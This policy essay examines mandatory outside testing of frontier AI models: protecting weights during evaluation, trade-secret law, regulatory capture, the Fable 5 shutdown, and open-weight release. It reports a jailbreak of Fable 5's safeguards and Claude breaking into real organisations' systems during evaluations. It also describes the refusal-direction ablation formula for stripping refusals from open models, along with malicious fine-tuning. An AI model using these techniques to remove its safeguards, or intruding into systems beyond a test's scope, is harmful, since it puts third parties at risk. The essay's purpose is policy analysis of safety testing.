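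Developers have had security incidents that did not involve outside evaluators. An intruder read OpenAI employees' internal discussions in 2023, and American prosecutors charged a Google engineer in 2024 with stealing the company's AI secrets. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported that members of a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location partly from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic said it had found no evidence of harm to its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos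 AI model*. In October, Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) described AI agents getting into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software.

The forum group seems to have used the model without obtaining its weights. Incident reports under the FRONTIER Act would cover stolen weights but would not clearly cover unauthorised use of a restricted model.

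Evaluators have caused a different kind of security failure. Claude broke into real organisations' systems during tests in an environment run by Irregular, one of Anthropic's outside partners. In the worst case, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, so the incidents harmed outsiders but did not expose Anthropic's own secrets.

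These cases suggest that contractors, customers and staff are currently a larger risk than testers, partly because there are so many more of them. A mandate would narrow that gap by adding testers and giving them deeper access. The safest mandate would not require developers to move the weights.

### Testing without handing over the weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. If the weights stay on the developer's servers and the tester's connection can carry only one gigabyte a day, copying them would take almost three years. The same connection could still carry far more text than any tester could read. Tlaie and Farrell describe an arrangement they call de facto white-box access, in which testers run whatever analysis they like on the model but can't copy it.

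Developers can also have testers work on their premises. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered this the best format but not yet feasible, although METR now has staff working inside Anthropic. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) borrows other precautions from company mergers, where a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential files in a secure room and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Developers could also issue monitored laptops and temporary accounts, and log every file a tester opens. These precautions take staff time, and a tester who works on the company's machines may worry that the company is watching the tests.

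Classified computing mainly protects the government's secrets, such as test questions about nuclear weapons. CAISI's agreements already allow for it. But to run the whole model inside a classified facility, the developer has to put a copy of the weights there, which makes the facility another target for theft. Private testers without security clearances couldn't take part, and export controls may prevent foreign staff from seeing some of the material.

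A newer method tries to protect both sides' secrets. It uses a secure enclave, a locked-off area inside a processor that even the owner of the computer isn't supposed to be able to read. The test goes roughly like this:

1. The enclave starts up, and the chip creates a temporary key that encrypts everything in its memory.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the tester each check it against the software they agreed to.
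3. The developer uploads the weights and the tester uploads the questions, both encrypted.
4. The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends enclaves because insiders and intruders can bypass some ordinary security measures. Enclaves also help testers keep their questions from the developer. Otherwise, the questions may end up in the training data of the developer's next model, making the test worthless.

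Anthropic, UK AISI and the nonprofit OpenMined tried the method in 2024. The test took less than two hours, but it used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and public biology questions (Beers and Toner, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, 2025). The secrecy was also incomplete, since Anthropic could read UK AISI's test code and the evaluators could see the model's architecture (*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, 2025).

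In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported the first trial with real secrets on both sides. The auditing organisation AVERI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused questions from MLCommons, an industry body that publishes benchmarks. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of questions about harmful content in Singapore. This kind of encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work.

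The trial still required a good deal of trust in Google. AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all of Google's code, some of which was proprietary. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud service and helped to verify the enclave's fingerprint. Enclaves protect a tester on the assumption that the cloud company and the chip maker won't work together against it, which is much less reassuring when the cloud company is also the developer being tested. In October 2025 academic researchers also published an attack called TEE.fail that extracted secret keys from processors of this type, using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment.

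Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is small enough to run on a single graphics chip, but the largest models need many machines, and the enclave method has not yet worked at that scale. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. Enclaves also suit a fixed list of questions better than weeks of improvised attacks, because both sides would have to approve each new program. A developer could withhold approval to block an awkward test, and Beers and Toner suggest that legislation should then require it to cooperate.

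### What the law says about secret data

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can show it to someone who has promised confidentiality without losing legal protection, but publishing it ends that protection permanently. Developers could therefore object that a law forcing them to reveal training methods takes their property.

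The main American precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) secret test data in order to sell its pesticides. Congress later allowed the agency to publish much of this data and to use it when judging competitors' products. The Court agreed that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation if it destroys their value. The answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed over the data:

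| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Would disclosure be a taking of property? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No clear promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as a trade secret | Yes, so the government would have to pay |
| From October 1978 | Use and disclosure on stated terms | No, because Monsanto knew the terms |

A testing law would be easiest to defend in court if it stated in advance what developers must hand over, who would see it and what officials could publish. It couldn't safely change the terms for information that companies had already given CAISI under a promise of confidentiality, because that information would resemble Monsanto's data from the 1970s.

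Later cases make the precedent less certain. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report their ingredients, because the state could then have published them. In 2015 the Supreme Court said that selling raisins isn't a special benefit the government can grant in return for property, unlike permission to sell dangerous pesticides. A court would have to decide whether selling a frontier model is more like selling raisins or pesticides. But the question arises mainly if the government publishes a secret or lets competitors use it. A test would be much easier to defend if its results stayed with officials.

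Public-records law is less of an obstacle. Americans can request federal documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year.

Drug and pesticide regulators separate safety findings from the methods behind a product. The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs but keeps manufacturing processes secret. The EPA can release pesticide safety data to the public, but Congress barred it from knowingly giving the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies. An AI regulator could similarly publish, for example, that a filter failed after 40 hours of expert attack, but withhold the details of the attack and the filter's design.

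### Confidentiality in Illinois, Congress and the EU

| | Illinois, S.B. 315 | FRONTIER Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders see | Auditors see the full versions of what the company publishes | Verifiers see records, staff and systems | Evaluators get "appropriate" access |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted audit report | A summary and a redacted report | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
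| Who can check the redactions | The auditor, who sees both versions | The Under Secretary, who must rule on a challenge within 30 days | The AI Office, which gets a fuller report |

The Code doesn't define "appropriate", so a developer and its evaluator have to argue about what it means under deadline. Charnock and colleagues propose their levels of access partly to settle such arguments.

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives has the most detailed rules. It would let a developer forbid its annual auditor to take notes, make copies or remove documents, and insist that the auditor read everything on site. An IVO would face narrower limits, which makes sense because it needs more freedom to investigate. But an auditor who can't keep notes will find it hard to defend a disputed conclusion a year later.

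The Act also creates a security problem. Each IVO must keep its unredacted reports and the supporting material for at least five years, so a firm that worked for three developers would hold a large file of their weaknesses. The licensing conditions listed in the Act cover a verifier's independence, methods and staff but not its computer security, although the Under Secretary could add such a rule. State attorneys general may also ask for verifiers' reports. The Act exempts the federal copies from federal records requests, but that exemption doesn't extend to state records laws.

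Anthropic proposed stricter handling in its June framework. Evaluators couldn't copy or keep confidential information, and anyone with privileged access would need security in proportion to the damage a breach could do. Evaluators could otherwise publish what they liked, including complaints about the company. A sensible compromise would let evaluators keep the evidence for their conclusions under seal on the developer's premises, where only a court or the regulator could open it.

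### What precautions can't prevent

Testers can remember what they learn even if they work in an enclave or secure room. Someone who has studied how two rivals train their models may unintentionally carry an idea from one to the other. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. This would help, but it would also make the job less attractive in a field that is short of staff. A foreign intelligence service could also try to recruit a tester, as it could any of the developer's own employees.

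Deciding how much of a test report to publish is harder. If a tester finds a way round a safeguard and the developer can fix it, the tester can publish the details after the fix, as security researchers do with ordinary software. But some flaws have no known fix. Publishing their details would help attackers, while withholding them would leave customers relying on a safeguard that the developer and the government both know is broken. The FRONTIER Act lets companies redact anything necessary to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover almost every such flaw. A regulator could at least publish how long the safeguard lasted and whether the developer has fixed it.

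## Whether a mandate would favour the largest companies or political interests

A testing law would give someone power over the whole industry, and critics disagree about who would end up using it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, uses the term "regulatory capture" for cases where an industry co-opts regulation to serve private interests over public welfare. Opponents of mandates use the term both for the fear that compliance costs would keep newcomers out and for the fear that the largest developers would write the tests. Another fear, which isn't capture in this sense, is that officials would use their power over releases for purposes other than safety.

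### Would the cost keep newcomers out?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through "fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting startups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system to discipline the companies, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

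The argument that a mandate would favour the largest companies rests on the fixed costs of certification. According to Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification demands, while startups and open-source developers would find the process much harder. Steven Sinofsky, who led products at Microsoft for decades, thinks governments are rushing to regulate a technology they don't yet understand. In *AI Doesn’t Need New Rules Yet* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), he also argues that open source has historically sped up innovation. A small company can build a product on a free model without paying for a training run. If the publisher stopped releasing that model because of certification costs, the small company might have to buy access from one of the largest companies.

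Privacy law offers some evidence that regulation can favour the largest companies. The economist Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for European visitors in the week after the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018. The sites mostly kept the biggest vendors, such as Google, so concentration in that market rose by 17%. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, though not among advertising vendors.

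The privacy rules applied to companies of almost any size, but the American frontier laws exempt nearly all of them. CSIS thought S.B. 53's main duties would in practice apply to only two companies, and the FRONTIER Act's verification requirement would apply to about five. No startup that builds on someone else's model is close to those thresholds today.

The harder case is a company that grows into the requirements. Khan calls the audit and evaluation duties in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" at the point where a startup enters the frontier tier, and says the effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. If audits and outside tests cost $10 million a year, they would take 2% of revenue at a company on S.B. 53's $500 million threshold, but about 0.015% at Anthropic, based on its recent pace of $17 billion a quarter.

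A $10 million testing bill would add about 7% to the computing cost of a training run of 10^26 operations, which is a real burden but unlikely to decide whether a company enters the market. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so such a run takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is around $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations, with no revenue condition, so by the same arithmetic its heaviest duties could reach a company that had spent only $14 million on computing. Fixed compute thresholds also cover smaller companies as chips get cheaper, unless the law adds a revenue or spending condition.

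A mandatory wait before release would hurt newcomers more than an audit would. An established developer can keep selling its previous model while officials examine the new one. A startup with a single model and costs of $50 million a month would spend that much during a 30-day review and earn nothing. The argument that a mandate would keep out new companies is therefore much stronger against government approval than against audits or disclosure.

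### Whoever writes the test controls the rule

A statute might require extra safeguards for any model that can "substantially automate AI research" and leave an agency to choose the test tasks and the cut-off score. A model might score 90% on short programming jobs and need the extra safeguards, but score 30% on month-long projects and avoid them. A developer that knows its own model's weak points could recommend the month-long projects for respectable scientific reasons, and Congress would never vote on the choice of tasks.

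Khan thinks this influence over measurement would last longer than influence over the statute itself. OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI the formal author of the methods for measuring AI that improves itself, but have it work with developers and use figures they supply. Khan accepts that some industry input is unavoidable, because most of the expertise is inside the companies. She would have CAISI publish its methods, get independent validation and keep the final say. She also wants binding requirements to go through public notice and comment, which would expose lobbying but slow updates to the tests.

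Large companies could gain an advantage by helping to write the standards. After the June order against Fable 5, the White House and Anthropic began drafting a joint framework for judging when a security risk justifies government intervention, according to Politico reporting cited in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic works with White House after AI security scare*. Other companies may have to meet criteria that a competitor helped write.

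Karpf objects more broadly to letting a company's chief executive lead the debate. He believes Dario Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but notes that it hasn't led Anthropic to delay its planned stock market listing. He thinks Amodei's September proposals would mostly make rivals adopt Anthropic's existing practices. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects an evaluator who works beside its staff for a fifth of that to eventually apply for one. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

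Writing from the left, Noah (2026) also wants regulation in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, but doesn't want the rules left to Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither writer argues against mandates. Karpf complains that monitoring doesn't work without government enforcement, which is an argument for compulsory examiners with public salaries and legal powers. A proposal can also be sound even if it suits the company that makes it. A better test is whether it would bind that company too, and the framework Anthropic published in June would let the government block Anthropic's own releases.

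### Company money against mandates

Much of the political money has gone toward opposing compulsory testing, which suggests that a mandate would not favour the largest developers. Leading the Future, the political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, still had $31 million at the end of the second quarter of 2026, after passing $20 million to affiliated groups, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. In May, technology billionaires persuaded Trump to back off an order on frontier models that the administration was considering (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). Industry opposition also helped to remove the outside-evaluation clauses in California and New York.

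This is good evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole wants a mandate to shut out competitors. It is weaker evidence against capture, because companies can also capture a regulator by keeping its rules weak. OpenAI's blueprint would let developers launch when CAISI runs late, and Anthropic's October draft would have let evaluators certify themselves. Both would have displaced stricter state laws. A legislator worried about capture should probably examine provisions like these more closely than the cost of an audit.

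### How Washington shut down Fable 5

The fear of political misuse became concrete on 12 June 2026, but the dispute had started earlier. In the spring Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many abroad, due to receive its restricted Mythos model. The administration approved the list, and the company later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a global telecommunications firm soon after the government asked it to. The National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out on 9 June.

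That week, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, got past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

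The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw its models. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, in the United States or abroad, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. By 10 p.m. the company had taken both models offline for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

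The two sides disagree about what happened in between. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reported Sacks as saying that Amodei had refused to repair or withdraw the model and that the administration then acted "reluctantly". Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the launch, and that a source close to the company denied it had refused to resolve the problem. The two sides may have meant different things by a fix. Press accounts suggest officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many independent experts think no developer can build. Blocking only Amazon's technique was much easier, and Anthropic did it within weeks.

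The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce appears to have used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement. It had mostly used these letters to stop chip sales to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the authority plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had no interagency review and didn't need one. He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026).

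Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, but talks had stalled by 16 June. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that Lutnick let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had added a filter against the Amazon technique. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026), it had also agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a phrase that could cover much more than a software filter. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order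 and found both extraordinarily strong.

Several facts make the order look like punishment. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the shutdown, and officials reportedly planned no similar controls on models with comparable hacking skills. But Sacks denied any link to earlier disputes, the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the government soon asked OpenAI to limit a launch too. Outsiders can't tell whether the order was punishment because the administration never published its reasons.

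### Why both sides cite the case

Sexton uses the episode to argue for a mandate, because decisions that depend on a company's relationship with the president give the public no assurance of safety. Anthropic similarly repeated on the evening of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute.

Opponents see Anthropic's shutdown as a preview of what a licensing office would do. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* warns that arbitrary orders will make companies slow to release new models. The newsletter also suspects that Anthropic will propose a formal approval system as the remedy and so benefit from its own shutdown. Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* makes the same prediction. Opponents can add that Trump's executive order of 2 June, as the newsletter Hyperdimensional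 noted, stated that nothing in its testing section authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later the administration used a different law to impose a licence requirement anyway. If it had held an explicit veto over releases, it wouldn't have had to stretch the export rules.

The two camps are closer than this suggests, since Out of Control also calls for Congress to pass a framework with clear standards and civilian control. The June case is a better argument for limiting the power to stop a model than for compulsory testing. Anthropic says the US government, UK AISI and private groups had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. More testing wouldn't have helped, because nobody had agreed how serious a flaw had to be to justify stopping the model.

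### Protections against political misuse

The Atlantic Council made some of the most specific proposals after the shutdown. The government would publish its criteria, and the export control bureau could restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. Any finding of broad, ongoing harm would go to the commerce and intelligence committees in both chambers within 48 hours. An emergency order would lapse after 30 days without new evidence. The table applies these and other protections to the June case.

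| Protection | What it would have changed in June | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Officials would have had to show that the flaw was serious enough | Criteria go out of date as models change |
| Written finding, sent to Congress | Legislators would have seen the evidence by 14 June | Congress can rarely lift an order quickly |
| Expiry after 30 days | Nothing, because the models returned after 19 days | Officials can renew the order |
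| Court review | Anthropic could have challenged the evidence | Judges often defer on national security |
| A body independent of the president | The White House couldn't have made the decision itself | The president may be able to dismiss its members |
| A choice of licensed testers | Anthropic could have offered an outside opinion on the flaw | Companies may choose lenient testers, and an official may still decide |

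Court review could be faster than its critics expect. Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026 over its Pentagon blacklisting, and a federal judge blocked parts of the blacklisting that month. But the 2018 export control law exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies, so a company challenging one usually has to argue that officials broke the Constitution or exceeded their powers. A testing statute could give developers a normal right to sue, as the FRONTIER Act would for final emergency orders.

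A testing body is harder to make independent of the president. Trump dismissed members of several supposedly independent agencies in 2025, and the Supreme Court let removals take effect while the lawsuits continued. CAISI has even less protection because it is part of the Commerce Department, and the White House removed its director in April after four days in the job. Private verifiers would be harder to dismiss, but under the FRONTIER Act they need a Commerce licence and, if they find a danger, can only refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

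Requiring published criteria and a written finding would probably have made the most difference in June, because Anthropic could have answered a specific accusation. These protections would work only if Congress also limited the older powers. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. If a testing law did not limit those tools, a developer could pass every required test and still receive a letter like Lutnick's.

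## Applying the requirement to open-weight models

Anthropic was able to take Fable 5 offline within hours of Lutnick's letter because it ran the model on its own servers. A similar letter to the developer of an open-weight model would come too late, because other people would already have copies.

### What publication changes

A company that sells access to a model can filter questions and answers, close suspicious accounts and fix faults quickly. These safeguards don't apply to copies of an open-weight model that other people run, and the developer can't see how people use them. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which users can remove cheaply.

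In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues showed one way to make open-weight models stop refusing harmful requests. They recorded the internal signals of 13 open chat models as the models read harmful and harmless requests. In each model, the difference between the average signals for the two sets gave a direction, *r*. With *r* scaled to length one, replacing every internal signal *x* with *x* − (*r*·*x*)*r* removes that direction. The models then mostly stopped refusing and lost little of their other skills. A user can make the change permanent by editing the weights, with no further training.

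Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained small models on text with hazardous biology filtered out. The models resisted 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, but could still use dangerous information that a user pasted into the question.

Openness also has safety benefits. Outsiders with the weights have the deepest access, without needing a confidentiality agreement or a developer's permission. Users also depend less on a few companies and on the government that regulates those companies. Approved organisations lost Mythos 5 overnight in June, whereas a bank running a downloaded model would have kept access. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations argued in a summer 2026 letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition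 and contribute to security. They asked for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions.

Both sides have reason to care about when models are tested. A tester who finds a fault in a closed model a week after launch can still help fix it, but only a test before publication can prevent the release of open weights.

### The marginal-risk test

The danger of a new open model depends partly on what people could already do without it. Early in 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a six-part method for assessing the risk a model adds, called marginal risk. An assessor identifies a threat, estimates the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that there was too little research at the time to measure marginal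 risk for most kinds of misuse.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, reached a similar view. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

The result of a marginal-risk assessment depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Suppose a new open model gives an amateur a 3.5% chance of making a dangerous pathogen. This figure and the others in this table are invented.

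| Compared with | Chance of success already | Extra successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Books and web search | 1% | 2.5 |
| The best open model already published | 3% | 0.5 |
| The best closed model, if its safeguards failed | 5% | None |

Five more releases, each raising the chance by half a percentage point, would bring it to 6%. Each would seem nearly harmless compared with the one before it, and the least careful developer would set the baseline for the others.

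The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses a stricter comparison for some risks. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot. It also counts help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". A developer might still argue that anything a free model provides is public, and a court would have to reconcile the two clauses.

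The 2024 findings are out of date because open models have become much more capable. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese, among the capable ones. He cites a July estimate by UK AISI that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. With that lag, downloadable models would have matched the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, between August and November. This estimate of the general gap may not fit one unusually strong model, but it is no longer safe to assume that open models add little to what a search engine offers for hacking.

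### What a meaningful test would include

Outside testers of an open-weight model should start with the weights as the developer plans to publish them, without the filters that surround a hosted product. They should remove the model's refusals, then train it further on harmful tasks, as a capable criminal group might. They should also give it tools such as web browsing and a command line, because an attacker would have them.

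OpenAI did most of this itself before it published gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used trial and error to train the model on them, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it to find hidden flags in practice targets. They then compared the altered model with other closed- and open-weight models.

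Even after this training, gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It may have slightly raised the biological ability available in open models, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open model already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work, and the results contributed to the decision to publish.

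This test is a good model for a legal requirement because OpenAI used its own advanced training methods against its own product. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method and suggested changes, many of which OpenAI adopted. But OpenAI chose the tasks, the danger level and the comparison, and it did not need outside approval to release the weights. Its finding that similar open models already existed also depended partly on what other developers had chosen to release.

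A release test for open-weight models needs a safety margin, because people will keep improving a model after it is published. Suppose the limit is a score of 50 and the fine-tuned model scores 40. If better tools and training methods add one point a month, the model reaches the limit after ten months. The maker of a closed model could then tighten access, but an open developer would have to allow for these gains before publishing, and nobody can predict them well.

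CAISI has tested Chinese open models after their publication, which only requires downloading them. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions as agents built on the American models. These results help a company choose a model, but they are less useful for judging the danger from criminals, who could remove the refusals from an American open model too. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models solved fewer hacking tasks than the American ones is more useful for that purpose.

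### How the rules treat open weights

Most American rules apply the same duties to open and closed models. Slater objects that policy proposals often assume one company controls a product's distribution and what happens downstream, which an open developer can't do. For safety, the more serious weakness is that few of the rules require an outside test before publication.

| Rule | When a developer publishes weights | Outside test before publication |
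|---|---|---|
| S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer owes the same report as for any release | Not required |
| Illinois, S.B. 315 | The same, with a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Not required |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A new report, even for a model already on sale, if the change calls for a new risk assessment | Not required; verifiers report at least every six months |
| EU AI Act | Full duties for models with systemic risk; less paperwork for other open models | Only under the voluntary code |
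| White House framework, August 2026 | American open models are exempt | None |
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval before release | Yes, by licensed verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The model must meet government standards before deployment | Yes, by government evaluators |

Audits or evaluations at fixed intervals work much worse for open weights than for closed ones. Under the FRONTIER Act's six-month schedule, a verifier could find a dangerous ability months after the weights are published, when an emergency order could no longer retrieve the copies. Representative Trahan has since published a revised version that, according to Hashim and colleagues, would let the government block dangerous models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate would also cover publication, because it counts open-source release as deployment.

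The White House exempted open-weight models from its voluntary tests. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the August framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. On the same day, officials told leading companies that the government would not safety-test open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). The exemption makes some sense while American open models are less capable than the closed ones officials have already seen, but it makes little sense for a developer that plans to publish the weights of a leading model, because a government could never reverse that release.

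### Do today's open models reach the thresholds?

A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight in use per token, or word fragment, of training text. DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, used 37 billion weights at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold of 10^25 but below the American one of 10^26.

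Many newer Chinese models also use only a small share of their weights for each token. A model that uses 60 billion would need about 280 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, 19 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. This estimate is rough because reinforcement learning adds to the total, but the leading Chinese models are probably still below the American threshold. American developers also publish weights, as xAI has done with older models, so the first open model above 10^26 may come from one of them.

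A compute threshold can miss a model that hacks well but took little computation to train. The European Commission can designate such a model as posing a systemic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

Revenue conditions cause a similar problem, because a laboratory that gives its models away may earn very little. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*, criticised the June draft for letting a rich laboratory with no revenue train frontier models without any obligations. The July bill gives such a laboratory reporting duties, but would still exempt it from the safety framework and the annual audit if its revenue over three years stayed at or below $50 million, however much it spent.

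### When the developer is abroad

The FRONTIER Act applies to any developer in "interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese company whose models Americans use. Congress could impose duties on such a company, but fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026) would have little effect if it had no American assets. The EU could order a foreign developer to withdraw its model from the European market, but would face the same difficulty with copies.

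A government has more control over businesses at home. The United States, for example, could stop American cloud companies from hosting an untested model or bar federal contractors from using it. That would reduce ordinary commercial use, but a criminal could still download the weights from a server abroad. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) similarly argues that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

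Opponents of a mandate argue that it would bind only American open developers and move their users to Chinese models. The strength of that argument depends on the model. If an American model is no more dangerous than a Chinese one already online, blocking it prevents almost no harm. If a leading American company wanted to publish its best closed model, blocking the release could keep its hacking ability out of criminals' hands for about four to seven months, by UK AISI's estimate, giving defenders time to repair software. A requirement that applied only to models well ahead of every published one would avoid most of the harm to American open developers. The testing office would have to keep measuring the best open models, which CAISI already does in part.

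### When somebody else changes the model

A third party can make an open model more dangerous with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which hostile fine-tuning would almost never reach.

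The FRONTIER Act is less clear about companies that adapt open models. It counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a startup that spent $5,000 adapting an open model already trained with more than 10^26 operations would become a frontier developer and have to publish reports. The rule-writers would probably want to exempt such a startup, since the company may know little about the original training.

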